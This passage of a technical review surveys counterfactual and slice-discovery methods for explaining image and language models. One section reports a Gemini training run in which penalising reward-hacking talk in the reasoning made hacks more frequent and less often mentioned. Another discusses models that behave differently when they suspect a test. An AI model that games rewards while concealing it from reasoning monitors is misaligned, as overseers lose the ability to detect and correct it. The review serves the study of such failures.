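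*Counterfactual Contrastive Analysis* (He and Gori, 2026) leaves out the classifier. Its method learns what differs between images of patients and images of healthy people, then swaps only those features. The paper presents independence from a classifier's biases as an advantage. That makes sense for studying a disease, but someone who wants to know whether a particular classifier is biased needs a method that uses that classifier.

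### Requirements for a good counterfactual

Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, argue that existing methods focus too narrowly on realism and small changes. They propose three broader requirements, which they adapt from a 1993 paper on expert systems:

- **Fidelity:** the change is plausible, and the classifier responds to it strongly, not through a local quirk.
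- **Understandability:** only a few meaningful features change.
- **Sufficiency:** the user sees several different counterfactuals for the same image, since a classifier may respond to several features.

SCE trains a smoother copy of the classifier and follows the copy's gradients to change the image, while a diffusion model keeps the image realistic. SCE then restores the original pixels wherever a change isn't needed. After finding one change that flips the decision, it blocks that change and searches for another. For a classifier of blond hair, SCE found that darkening the hair flipped the decision, and so did making the face look more masculine. The second change revealed a shortcut that the classifier had learned from training data in which few of the men were blond.

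To test fidelity, they trained a second copy of each classifier from a different random starting point and checked whether the counterfactuals also flipped the copy's decision. In one experiment, they pasted a copyright tag into photographs of faces so that the tag correlated with smiling. DiME flipped the original classifier's decision for 88.5% of the images, but only 12% of those flips also worked on the copy. SCE flipped 94%, and all of those flips worked on the copy.

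This test probably favours SCE, because SCE finds its counterfactuals with the help of a similar copy. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (Bender, Kunz and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by some of the same researchers, also reports that an edit can pass such tests without being meaningful. On the blond-hair task, 96.5% of SCE's flips carried over to the copy, yet SCE often painted masks and odd textures onto the faces. Some adversarial patterns work on many networks, so agreement between networks doesn't show that a person would recognise the change. The paper gives more weight to whether counterfactuals help repair a classifier.

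### Finding and removing shortcuts

*Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer and colleagues, 2025) introduces the repair method. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's body language.) A program generates counterfactuals, and a "teacher" decides whether each one changed the feature the task is about. For a smile classifier, a counterfactual is "true" if the decision flips because the mouth changed and "false" if it flips because the copyright tag changed, a distinction also used in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026). The method adds the false counterfactuals to the training data with their original labels and retrains the classifier. A face that is still not smiling but has a different tag teaches the classifier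 to ignore the tag.

The researchers tested this on five datasets. For four of them, they used 1,000 images and made the shortcut predict the label very closely. The fifth contained 1,507 microscope images of follicles from rat ovaries. Biologists define a follicle's stage by its layers of cells, but larger follicles in these images were usually at a later stage. The accuracies below give equal weight to four groups, the two classes with and without the shortcut, so guessing gives 50%.

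| Task | Shortcut | Original classifier | Random edits by the same generator | Counterfactuals with a teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square | Background brightness | 51.1% | 54.9% | 94.5% |
| Smiling | Copyright tag | 51.3% | 63.1% | 79.6% |
| Blond hair | Being male or female | 72.7% | 72.7% | 79.1% |
| Tumour in tissue | Hospital | 55.3% | 55.3% | 78.7% |
| Stage of a follicle | Size of the follicle | 65.9% | 65.9% | 83.9% |

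These results are good evidence that the counterfactuals had found features the classifiers relied on. If the counterfactuals had changed only things the classifiers already ignored, retraining on them should have done little. The column for random edits shows that extra generated images weren't enough by themselves. The paper also reports a control in which the teacher answered at random, and the classifier fell to chance. That control shows that wrong labels do harm, but it can't show whether extra images help by themselves, because the images it added were wrongly labelled.

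The teacher in the main experiments was another network, trained on data without the shortcut. A company with such data could train its classifier on it directly. A human teacher also improved the classifier, but the researchers report this result only for the squares.

The repair also depended heavily on the search method. With the earlier method ACE in place of SCE, accuracy on the squares and the tumours didn't improve, and with DiME, accuracy on the tumours fell to 48.4%.

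The 2026 method, DiDAE, is much faster because it needs no gradients. It uses a large existing network that turns images into lists of numbers, and a dictionary of directions in the space of those lists, many of which correspond to something recognisable. It moves an image's list along one direction, turns the result back into a picture, and runs the real classifier on it. It counts a flip as verified only if the classifier changes its answer and the new picture has moved in the intended direction.

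Verifying the predicted flips changed the results considerably. Bender, Kunz and colleagues trained a classifier to tell fireboats from lifeboats, and deliberately made jets of water a shortcut. A simple approximation of the classifier predicted 444 flips for the water-jet direction, of which 92 were verified. For a direction that the dictionary labels "hertfordshire", it predicted 309 flips, of which only 4 were verified. The approximation alone would have made the second direction seem nearly as important as the first.

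DiDAE also found an apparent shortcut that nobody had planted. A classifier of freight cars and passenger cars responded to a view along railway tracks, and it labeled some pictures of empty track as freight cars. Retraining raised its average accuracy from 96.4% to 97.2%. But the test had only 28 freight cars with tracks, and getting one more of them right would raise the average by 0.9 points, so this improvement is weak evidence. The edits also often rearranged the whole scene instead of just adding tracks, so they don't establish that the tracks flipped the decision.

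### What one flip proves

A flip proves that the whole change was enough to alter the decision for that image. If the change had several parts, one of them might have been enough on its own, which the user can test by undoing the parts separately.

Flipping the decision on one image doesn't prove that the changed feature matters for other images. In Winkler and colleagues' study, the mildest of the harmful scale bars flipped the decision for only some of the benign moles, so someone who saw a flip after testing a single mole might have concluded that the bar always causes a false alarm. To make a general claim, a researcher has to apply the same change to many images and count the flips.

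A flip also doesn't show that the changed feature is the only one that could have flipped the decision. Suppose again that a network answers "melanoma" if a photograph contains a ruler, an ink mark or both. For a photograph with neither, a search might return a version with a ruler. Adding a ruler is enough to flip the decision, but adding an ink mark would also have worked.

Failing to find a flip proves even less, because the search may have got stuck. ACE found a flip for 3.4% of the images of squares, while SCE found one for all of them.

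## Editing prompts to test explanations of language models

Text is easier to edit than a photograph because a researcher can change one word of a prompt, know exactly what changed and rerun the language model without needing an image generator. As with images, researchers can search for the smallest edit that flips the model's answer. They can also use edits to test an explanation proposed by a person, an interpretability tool or the model itself. If a candidate's gender is supposed to explain a hiring recommendation, changing the gender should change the recommendation. It is harder to decide what else in the prompt should change along with the gender.

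### The causal effect of a concept

Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERTy*, define the causal effect of a concept on a model's output as a difference between two averages:

effect(c → c′) = E[ f(X) | do(C = c′) ] − E[ f(X) | do(C = c) ]

C is the concept, c and c′ are two of its values, X is a text, and f(X) is the list of probabilities the model gives to the possible answers. Suppose a model reads interviews with nurses and estimates each nurse's risk of violence at work. If its average estimate is 18% when the nurses are women and 30% when they are men, the effect of changing the gender from female to male is 12 percentage points.

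The "do" marks an intervention, in which the researcher sets the value instead of comparing existing interviews that happen to differ in it. For a single text x, the effect is f(x′) − f(x), where x′ is the text as it would have been with the other value.

We often don't know what a text would have said if a concept in it had been different. If men and women tend to work in different departments, an interview with a male nurse might have described another department if he had been a woman. Changing only the name and pronouns measures the direct effect of gender with the department held fixed, while letting the department change too measures the total effect. Both are reasonable to measure, but they can differ a lot. Edits also change concepts by accident, because one word can carry several. A first name, for instance, indicates gender but may also suggest age or ethnicity.

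### Texts with a known causal model

In LIBERTy, Toker and colleagues avoid guessing what else should change by inventing the world the texts describe. They specify which concepts affect which and write an equation for each. In the interviews with nurses, the equation for the department is

department = 0.5 × gender + 0.4 × race + 0.4 + noise

rounded to a whole number from 0 to 3. Gender is 1 for a man and 0 for a woman, and race is 0 for an African American nurse. Department 1 is intensive care and department 2 is psychiatric care. For an African American man with a noise value of 0.8, the sum is 1.7, so he works in psychiatric care. To find the counterfactual, the program keeps the noise and changes the gender. The sum falls to 1.2, and the nurse now works in intensive care. One of the published pairs of interviews has exactly this change.

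GPT-4o then writes both texts in a pair from their concept values, using the same template and the same few invented personal facts for each. It must also generate the most likely word at every step, because random word choices would create differences between the texts that no concept caused.

| Dataset | Kind of text | What the model predicts | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workplace violence | Interview with a nurse | No violence, verbal or physical | 1,317 |
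| Disease detection | Post on a medical forum | The disease | 932 |
| CV screening | Personal statement | Weak, qualified or outstanding | 998 |

Thirteen annotators checked samples of the texts. They could find or infer 94% of the concept values overall but only 85% in the CV data, so some of the intended changes may barely show in the CVs.

The effects in LIBERTy are total effects, so a large effect of gender doesn't establish that a classifier responds to mentions of gender. A classifier that ignored every mention of gender but responded to the department would still show an effect, because changing the gender can change the department. To tell the difference, a researcher would have to change the gender while holding the department fixed.

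### How well explanation methods recover the effects

Toker and colleagues tested how well several explanation methods estimate these effects without access to the counterfactual texts. They measured the distance between the estimated and true effects, where 0 is perfect, and introduced a second score, order-faithfulness, which ignores the scale of the estimates. Given two possible changes to the same text, it checks whether the method correctly identifies which change raises each possible answer's probability more. Suppose changing a nurse's gender raises the probability of the answer "physical violence" by 0.20 and changing the nurse's age raises it by 0.05. A method that scores these changes 4 and 1 has the order right, although neither number is a probability. A perfect method has an order-faithfulness of 1, and one that orders the changes at random scores about 0.5 if there are no ties.

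These are the averages over five models and three datasets, except that the erasure method was tried only on the disease data and on models whose internals the researchers could alter:

| Method | Error | Order-faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Matching with a network trained on the task | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| Matching on predicted concept values | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| Matching with a general sentence-comparison network | 0.49 | 0.65 |
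| Counterfactuals written by Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Erasing the concept from the activations | 0.65 | 0.46 |

Matching uses existing texts instead of edited ones. It finds the three texts most similar to the original among those that have the new value of the concept, and compares the model's outputs on them with its output on the original.

The winning method had an advantage on one of the five models studied, a DeBERTa network trained to predict the labels, because it judges resemblance with another DeBERTa network trained to predict the same labels. On that model, the method had an error of 0.16 and an order-faithfulness of 0.88. On GPT-4o, which had no such training, its error was 0.48 and its order-faithfulness was 0.70, only slightly better than the other methods' results on GPT-4o.

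The poor result for written counterfactuals is more surprising, because they had beaten matching on an earlier benchmark of restaurant reviews. People wrote that benchmark's reference counterfactuals by making small edits to existing reviews, and Toker and colleagues argue that language models did well on it because they edit text much as people do. In LIBERTy, the editor has to work out what else would have changed. Gemini had never seen the invented equations, so it couldn't have known that a female nurse would be more likely to work in intensive care, while the matching methods could draw on 500 texts from the same invented world. This difference in information probably explains part of the gap, so the result is weak evidence against using written edits to measure direct effects.

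Toker and colleagues also compared four instructions for the editor on the CV data. They describe the best instruction as the one that holds the causes of the edited concept fixed and lets its consequences vary. In their results table, however, the instruction to hold everything else fixed did slightly better, with an order-faithfulness of 0.58 against 0.54. Both scored well below the best matching method.

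They also conclude that models such as GPT-4o respond little to demographic concepts, probably because their developers trained them not to. The evidence for this is mixed. GPT-4o's predictions changed less than those of the specially trained models when gender or age changed. But in the violence data, its predictions changed more with race than any other model's, and more than they should have under the invented equations.

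### Predicting what a prompt edit will do

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, started from things language models do with real prompts. Their program, CHIVE, works as follows:

1. It runs the model under study 30 times on each of 4,714 prompts, most of them from real conversations with chatbots.
2. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the responses and flags unexpected behaviours that occur in at least 30% of them.
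3. Opus edits the prompt in 10 to 15 ways to find the cause, and the program collects 30 new responses to each version. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, counts the responses that show the behaviour by answering the same yes/no question about each one.
4. Opus scores how well the experiments support the proposed cause, and the program discards investigations with low scores.

In one case, Gemma-3-27B had to explain a program that contained a function for picking random numbers. The function's two inputs are called "max" and "min", but entering 10 and 2 gives numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma described the range as if "max" were the upper limit in 26 of 30 responses. It made this mistake in only 1 of 30 after Opus renamed the inputs "a" and "b". Removing all the surrounding code made no real difference, and adding a comment that explained what the inputs did only lowered the error rate from 87%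 to 73%.

Karvonen and colleagues turned such experiments into claims that a particular edit would change how often a behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. They labelled a claim true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and left out those in between. This gap makes mislabelling by chance less likely. If a behaviour occurs half the time and an edit has no effect, two sets of 30 responses will differ by 50 points or more only about once in 7,000 comparisons. The false claims were also plausible, since each described an edit that Opus had selected as worth trying.

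For Gemma, the program produced 4,433 claims. Karvonen and colleagues kept 1,294 after removing those with a vague cause, those whose result a second agent couldn't reproduce, and those where the edit changed more than one thing. The last two checks each removed about a tenth of the claims they examined, so even a capable model editing a prompt to change one thing sometimes changes others.

The labels came from the measured rates. The judges whose accuracy Karvonen and colleagues tested were three AI models: Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each read the original conversation and a claim, then estimated the probability that the claim was true, without being able to run the edit. Some also received the output of a tool that reads the activations of the model under study. An activation oracle answers questions about activations in ordinary language, a natural-language autoencoder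 describes them in words, and a sparse autoencoder lists the features that are active. The table gives the AUC for each combination, where 0.5 is guessing:

| What the judge had | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Also an activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| Also a natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
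| Also a sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

None of the tools helped, and two of them made Gemini clearly worse. With the conversation alone, Opus was right about 73% of the true claims and 74% of the false ones. With the natural-language autoencoder, Opus was more likely to say that an edit wouldn't matter, so its accuracy fell to 63% on the true claims and rose to 81% on the false ones. Making more tool calls or reading more positions in the text didn't help Opus, and the result was the same for a second model under study, Qwen3-8B.

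The tools usually described both what the edit changed and the behaviour, but not the connection between them. Another AI judge checked the autoencoder's descriptions against 479 true claims and found the cause explicitly stated for only 3.

In an earlier run, the autoencoder's descriptions misled Opus. A user asked what kinds of goals streamers set on the video site Twitch, without naming a channel. Gemma looked up the channel "xqc", which it had copied from the default setting of an unrelated tool in the prompt. The descriptions mentioned famous streamers, and xQc is one, so Opus decided that changing the default setting wouldn't matter. When the investigator replaced it with "testchannel_abc123", the behaviour disappeared.

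The same kinds of tool have done well in earlier tests, where researchers trained a model to have a secret habit and asked an auditor to find it. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that such a habit leaves something odd in the activations that appears nowhere in the prompt. In an ordinary conversation, the cause of the model's behavior is usually in the prompt, where the judge can already read it.

The activations may still contain useful information about causes, because the judges could only read them, not change them as steering does. Nobody knows how accurate the best possible judge would be, since some effects may be unpredictable without running the edit. All the behaviours also had causes that a prompt edit could reveal, and anyone who can edit the prompt doesn't need the tool. But people want these tools for cases where nothing else can check the answer, and failing on cases with a known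 answer is a bad sign for those.

### Asking a model why it gave an answer

The easiest way to get an explanation of a language model's answer is to ask the model for one. Karvonen and colleagues tested these self-explanations with posts from people asking whether they had behaved badly. The user added an opinion, such as being pretty sure that the poster was not at fault, and the model's answer agreed with it. In half the cases, the model usually answered differently without the opinion, and in the other half it gave the same answer.

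When asked to explain its answers, Qwen3-8B mentioned the user's opinion in 1% of the cases where the opinion mattered and 1% of those where it didn't. Opus 4.8, explaining the same answers by Qwen, attributed them to the opinion every time. Both performed at chance because neither distinguished the two kinds of case. Opus would have scored perfectly on a test made up only of cases where the opinion mattered.

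Karvonen and colleagues then tested whether models' explanations of their own behavior helped other models, acting as judges, predict the effects of prompt edits. The explanations didn't help before the explaining models were trained on the findings of thousands of CHIVE investigations. After this training, the models wrote more specific explanations, which helped weak judges but misled strong ones because the details were often wrong.

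Training a model only to answer yes or no about the effect of each edit worked much better, and brought two models close to the accuracy of Opus 4.8. To test whether a model has an advantage because it can observe its own workings, the researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on the same claims about Qwen, and both on the same claims about Llama. Neither model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did. The models seem to have learned about behaviour from the examples, as an outsider would.

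### Self-written counterfactuals

A model can also explain an answer by rewriting the input so that its own answer would change. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) tested this on ten models with between 1 billion and 72 billion parameters. Each model classified a text, made a minimal edit meant to reverse its answer, and then classified the edited text. The two tasks were deciding whether a film review was positive or negative and deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

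| Model | Film reviews: answers flipped | Sentence pairs: answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 billion parameters | 3% | 22% |
| Llama, 70 billion | 82% | 87% |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion | 17% | 53% |
| Qwen, 72 billion | 94% | 94% |

Across all settings, the flip rate rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. Larger models also made more of their edits in passages that people had marked as evidence for the correct answer. Kalyvas and colleagues conclude that larger models are better at finding the evidence behind their own decisions.

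The flip rates don't establish that a model knows anything about itself. Changing "dull" to "engaging" in a film review would flip almost any competent classifier's answer, so a model can succeed just by knowing how reviews work. A low rate is ambiguous too, because a small model that called nearly every review positive would rarely change its answer, however good its edits were. A useful control would be to check whether one model's edits flip another model's answers as often as its own. If they do, as Karvonen and colleagues' comparison of Qwen and Llama suggests, a high flip rate is evidence of skill at the task rather than self-knowledge.

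Kalyvas and colleagues also asked the model to list the words that caused its answer before it edited them. In 15 of 20 settings, this produced the most plausible edits, meaning those that best matched the passages people had marked. But the edits didn't become more faithful, because they didn't consistently flip more answers. For the largest Qwen model, the flip rate on film reviews fell from 94% to 83%. The instruction to change only the listed words may explain part of the fall, since it leaves fewer ways to flip the answer.

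### Editing the picture a model says it relied on

*Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing for Faithfulness in Vision-Language Model Explanations* (Ding, Vasa and Ramadwar, 2025) applies the same idea to models that answer questions about images. The tested model answers a question and explains which visible features led to the answer. A language model picks out those features and writes instructions for changing them, which an image editor carries out. The tested model then answers the same question about the edited image. A language model acting as judge gives one point if the new answer fits the change and the new explanation acknowledges it, and zero otherwise.

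On 120 images with questions, the average score ranged from 0.44 for Llama 3.2 Vision to 0.67 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Much of that range may come from the judge. When Ding and colleagues replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro with Qwen3-235B to choose the features and judge the results, Gemini 2.5 Flash's score fell to 0.56, about what two other models had scored with the original judge. Changing the image editor made much less difference. Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026) likewise found in *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* that different measures of faithfulness can disagree substantially about self-explanations in text.

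An explanation can be right and still get a low score. In an example from the instructions to the editing model, a picture shows a man in full firefighting gear with a hose, and the edit replaces the hose with a cello. A model that still answers "firefighter" may have used both the hose and the gear, as in the example of the ruler and the ink mark. The same edit also turns the man into a woman, although the instructions call for only one change. If the model's answer were different, nobody could tell which of the two changes was responsible.

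### Written reasoning

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. Unlike an explanation written afterwards, this text can affect the answer, but it can still leave out what influenced the model. Karvonen and colleagues found several examples when they ran CHIVE on Qwen3-8B with its reasoning switched on. When asked to pick two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them, the model always chose *Phineas and Ferb*, and its reasoning attributed the choice to the show's popularity. The show was first on the list, and when the investigator moved it to the end, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 responses.

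Training can make such omissions more common. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) describe a run in which a penalty for reward hacking (getting a high training score by a trick instead of doing the task as intended) was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Over the run, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of hacking in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of hacks that the reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

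Anyone who monitored only the reasoning would have thought the problem was shrinking. If the number of hacks rose by the same 26%, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number left unmentioned rose from about 11 to about 46. In a comparable Google run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the training process, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is fairly good evidence that the penalty taught the model to stop mentioning hacks, though it comes from one small run that was not part of any released model.

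Google's figures depend on a way to detect hacks in the solutions without relying on the model's written reasoning. Prompt edits provide a similar check on reasoning. A researcher can change the suspected cause in the prompt and see whether the answer changes, even if the reasoning never mentions that cause.

### When models suspect a test

All these experiments assume that a model responds to an edited prompt as it would to a real one. If the model behaves differently when a prompt looks like a test, an edit can change the answer by making the prompt look more or less artificial. The replacement name in the Twitch case, "testchannel_abc123", might have this effect. The most likely explanation there is still that the model copied the default setting, but a second edit with an ordinary channel name would help rule out an effect of the artificial name. If both versions of a prompt look equally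 artificial, the comparison is fair, but its result may not hold in ordinary use.

Starting from real conversations, as CHIVE mostly does, reduces the problem. Researchers can also add or remove signs that the model is being tested and measure the effect. It is harder to find out whether a suspicion the model never mentioned affected a particular answer, because no edit is sure to remove only the suspicion. Karvonen and colleagues give this as an example of a case where people would have to rely on tools that read activations, so the failure of those tools on easier cases is a concern.

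## Grouping data to find systematic errors

Slice discovery is an attempt to find problems that nobody has thought of. A program searches a network's results on labelled test data for slices, or groups of examples, where the network does worse. A person or a language model then tries to describe what the examples in each slice have in common. By contrast, editing a prompt, pasting a ruler into a photograph, or looking for the concept "striped" in a network's activations tests a cause that somebody already suspects.

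*Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma et al., 2022) gives the example of networks that detect collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung by inserting a drain, and some networks learned to look for the drain. These networks often miss the condition in patients without a drain, which could be fatal. Hospital records may not show which X-rays contain a drain, in which case nobody can simply sort the images into those with and without one and compare the network's error rates.

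### What counts as an underperforming slice

Eyuboglu and colleagues' formal definition is that a network h underperforms on a slice S if

E[ ℓ(h(X), Y) | S = 1 ] < E[ ℓ(h(X), Y) | S = 0 ] − ε

X is an input and Y its correct label. S is 1 for examples in the slice and 0 for all others, ℓ is a measure of performance such as accuracy, and ε is the smallest gap that matters for the application. In the paper's experiments, ε was ten percentage points. A network that correctly labels 92% of the X-rays with a drain and 75% of those without one underperforms on the second group, because the gap of 17 points is larger than ε.

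*Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) measures the accuracy gap between a slice and the whole dataset, rather than between the slice and the remaining examples, which makes the gap smaller. If half the examples are in the slice, and accuracy is 70% inside it and 90% outside, accuracy on the whole dataset is 80%, so the gap is 10 points instead of 20.

Either inequality is easy to satisfy, because any network that makes mistakes has zero accuracy on the set of those mistakes. Both papers therefore also require a slice to be coherent, meaning that its examples share something a person would recognise. Neither inequality includes this requirement, and the methods differ mainly in how they try to meet it.

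### Grouping by appearance and error

Domino, the method that Eyuboglu and colleagues introduced, looks for examples that resemble each other and that the network gets wrong in the same way. For images, it has three steps:

1. **Embed.** CLIP, a network trained on captioned pictures, turns each image into a list of numbers called an embedding. It also turns phrases into embeddings, and a phrase gets one similar to those of the pictures it fits.
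2. **Slice.** A program sorts the images into groups using their embeddings, their correct labels and the network's predictions.
3. **Describe.** The program averages the embeddings in a group, subtracts the average for the group's most common class, and finds the best match in a list of thousands of phrases.

In the second step, the program chooses the groups that maximise

Σᵢ log Σⱼ P(j) · P(zᵢ | j) · P(yᵢ | j)^γ · P(ŷᵢ | j)^γ

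Here zᵢ is the embedding of image i, yᵢ is its correct label, ŷᵢ is the network's prediction, and j indexes the groups. The number γ sets how much the labels and predictions count. If γ is 0, the program groups images only by appearance. If γ is very large, the program mostly separates missed melanomas, false alarms and correct answers from one another, regardless of appearance.

To measure how often this works, Eyuboglu and colleagues assembled 1,235 test settings from photographs, X-rays and recordings of brain activity. Each had a known weak slice, which was rare in the training data, lacked a feature that usually went with the label, or was often mislabeled. Domino found the known slice in 36% of the settings, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. For photographs, its top-ranked phrase was the slice's name or a synonym in 35–41% of cases, depending on the type of slice.

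Where the weakness came from a correlated feature, simply sorting the images by correct label and prediction worked better on photographs. This makes sense because a shortcut tends to produce one kind of error. Domino missed nearly two-thirds of the known slices, so a search that finds nothing is weak evidence that a network has no weak slices. Eyuboglu and colleagues themselves warn that such tools could give people a false sense of security.

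### Grouping by influence

Images that look alike can be misclassified for different reasons. Wang, Adebayo and colleagues (2023), in *Error Discovery By Clustering Influence Embeddings*, want the errors in a slice to be "wrong for the same reason", and they define the reason by the training data. An influence score estimates how much the network's loss on a test example would change if one training example were left out and the network retrained:

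I(z′, z) = ∇L(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

where z′ is the training example, z is the test example, ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the network's weights, and H describes how the loss curves as the weights change. Two test examples belong together if the same training examples help and harm them. (Researchers also rank training examples by influence to detect shortcuts.)

Comparing every test example with every training example would produce very long lists of influence scores. Wang and colleagues' method, InfEmbed, instead compresses each example's gradient into about 100 numbers, so that multiplying two examples' lists entry by entry and adding the results approximates their influence score. It then groups the examples with K-means, a standard procedure that repeatedly assigns each example to the nearest of a chosen number of centres and moves each centre to the average of its examples.

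If the method uses only the gradients of the network's last layer, the similarity of two test examples is

[ (y − p) · (y′ − p′) ] × [ x · x′ ]

where y is the correct answer written as ones and zeros, p is the list of predicted probabilities, and x is the activations that feed into the last layer. Suppose a classifier gives a melanoma a 10% chance of being malignant, so that y − p is (0.9, −0.9). For another melanoma, to which it gives 20%, the first bracket is 1.44. For a melanoma that it correctly gives 95%, the bracket is only 0.09, and for a benign mole that it calls malignant with 90% probability, it is −1.62. Missed melanomas with similar activations therefore end up together, away from the false alarms.

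InfEmbed beat Domino in eight of nine comparisons on Eyuboglu and colleagues' test settings. On a second benchmark, InfEmbed found 91% of the planted weaknesses, compared with 85% for the earlier method PlaneSpot, but it also had a higher false discovery rate (15% against 7%).

Wang and colleagues also applied InfEmbed to a classifier that sorts news stories into four topics with 93% accuracy. In one slice, all 45 stories were labeled "business" but classified as "world". Many mentioned a foreign country, so Wang and colleagues suggest that country names may have caused the errors. In another slice, most of the 139 stories were labeled "science/technology" but classified as "business". These included stories about Google's new products and Intel's profits, so the labels may have been wrong rather than the classifier.

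### Grouping by attribution map

Domino and InfEmbed look for errors, but a network that relies on a shortcut can be right on all the test data. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, therefore group images by where the evidence for the answer seems to lie. Their method, spectral relevance analysis, works as follows:

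1. Compute an attribution map for every image of a class, using a method that passes the output backwards through the layers and divides it among the pixels.
2. Shrink the maps to the same small size.
3. Link each map to the maps most similar to it, and divide the resulting graph into groups with many links inside them and few between them.
4. Use the graph's eigenvalues, numbers that reflect how well connected it is, to judge how many groups there are. If the graph falls into k completely separate pieces, exactly k eigenvalues are zero, so a jump after the kth smallest suggests k groups.
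5. Show the groups to a person.

Lapuschkin and colleagues first studied an older type of classifier, not a deep network. The method found four groups among the horse pictures. The relevant pixels were on the horse and rider in one group, on hurdles and other surroundings in another, and on a source tag in the corner in the remaining two. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag. Cutting out the tag greatly weakened the classifier's prediction of "horse", and adding one to a picture of a Ferrari changed the prediction from "car" to "horse".

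The tag formed two groups because its position differs between upright and wide pictures. The method groups maps by the position of the bright pixels, so it can split one shortcut into several groups. For the same reason, it might miss a ruler that appears in a different place in every photograph.

A deep network had a shortcut that researchers had missed when they inspected heat maps for all 20 classes by hand. One group of heat maps for aeroplane pictures highlighted the borders, where the researchers' software had added padding to make the pictures square. This padding was usually plain blue, like the sky. Changing it strongly affected the network's output. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* points out that looking at maps one at a time can't show that a network consistently avoids shortcuts.

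### Can people describe the slices correctly?

Most of these methods output a set of examples, and a person has to work out what they have in common. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested whether people's descriptions of such sets were true of the network. They trained an image network to detect everyday objects and chose five of them: aeroplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli. For each object, they made four slices with Domino, four with PlaneSpot, and four by picking random images in which the network had missed the object. PlaneSpot groups images by the network's last-layer activations and its confidence.

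The participants were 15 computer science students with some experience of machine learning. Each saw 12 of the 60 slices, without knowing how they had been made. For each slice, they saw 20 images with the errors outlined in red, described a group on which they thought the network did worse, and marked the images that fitted the description. Three participants saw each slice, which gave 180 hypotheses.

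To check a hypothesis such as "broccoli on pizza", the researchers used CLIP to rank images of the object by how well they fitted the description, then labelled up to 40 matching images by hand. They needed at least 15 matching images to test a hypothesis, and found enough for 136 of the 180. They counted a hypothesis as correct if the network's accuracy was at least 20 percentage points lower on the matching images than on typical images of the object.

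| Source of the slices | Correct hypotheses | Images that fitted the description, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Domino | 73% | 12.9 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 |
| Random errors | 35% | 8.8 |

In the share of hypotheses that were correct, only the difference between Domino and random errors was statistically significant. Both algorithms' slices fitted their descriptions significantly better than the random errors did. Domino's slices fitted no better than PlaneSpot's, yet they led to correct hypotheses much more often. Across both algorithms, the number of images that fitted the description was almost uncorrelated with the size of the performance gap (correlation 0.08). When at least 15 of the 20 images fitted, 60% of the hypotheses were correct, about the same as for the two algorithms overall (61%).

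The participants also disagreed with each other. All three gave the same description for only 25% of the algorithms' slices, and for 30% they gave three different ones.

These percentages may be too high. The images used for checking seem to have come from the same collection the algorithms searched, so some of the errors that suggested a hypothesis may also have been counted as evidence for it. The check also left out the 44 hypotheses with too few matching images, and nobody knows how many of those were correct. But neither problem explains why a good fit predicted so poorly whether a hypothesis was correct.

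### How a slice can suggest a weakness that doesn't exist

Johnson and colleagues think the reason is that the algorithms are designed to return examples with many errors. Suppose a test set has 1,000 photographs of skin lesions with visible hair, and a classifier is right about 900 of them (90%), the same share as for photographs without hair. An algorithm that looks for similar images with many errors picks 20 of the 1,000, including 18 that the classifier got wrong. Accuracy on this slice is 10%, and everyone who sees it notices the hair. "Visible hair" correctly describes all 20 images, but hair doesn't lower the classifier's accuracy.

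A researcher can expose the mistake by measuring the classifier's accuracy on the whole group. If the researcher collects 200 new photographs with visible hair, the classifier should get about 180 right, and usually between 172 and 188. If the slice had been representative, the classifier would have got only about 20 right.

InfEmbed's news slices have the same problem. The method uses the correct labels to form its groups, so it is bound to gather errors together. Nine slices contained more than 90% of the classifier's 475 errors, and the classifier's accuracy on those slices was 3%. The slice of 45 business stories therefore doesn't show that the classifier often misclassifies business stories that mention a country. Testing that would require collecting all such stories, including those it classified correctly.

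Similarly, a pattern can cover many of a network's errors without being a weakness. *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (2026) describes simple filters that recognise the mistakes language models make when writing specialised code or chemical formulas. One filter matched 35% of one model's coding errors by checking for three commands that don't exist. Using any of these commands is always a mistake, so the filter identifies a real weakness. Another filter matched over 20% of a different model's errors in writing molecules by checking whether the formula contained a certain chemical group at least three times. That share alone doesn't show that such molecules are harder for the model, because they might be just as common among its correct answers.

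### Collecting every example that fits

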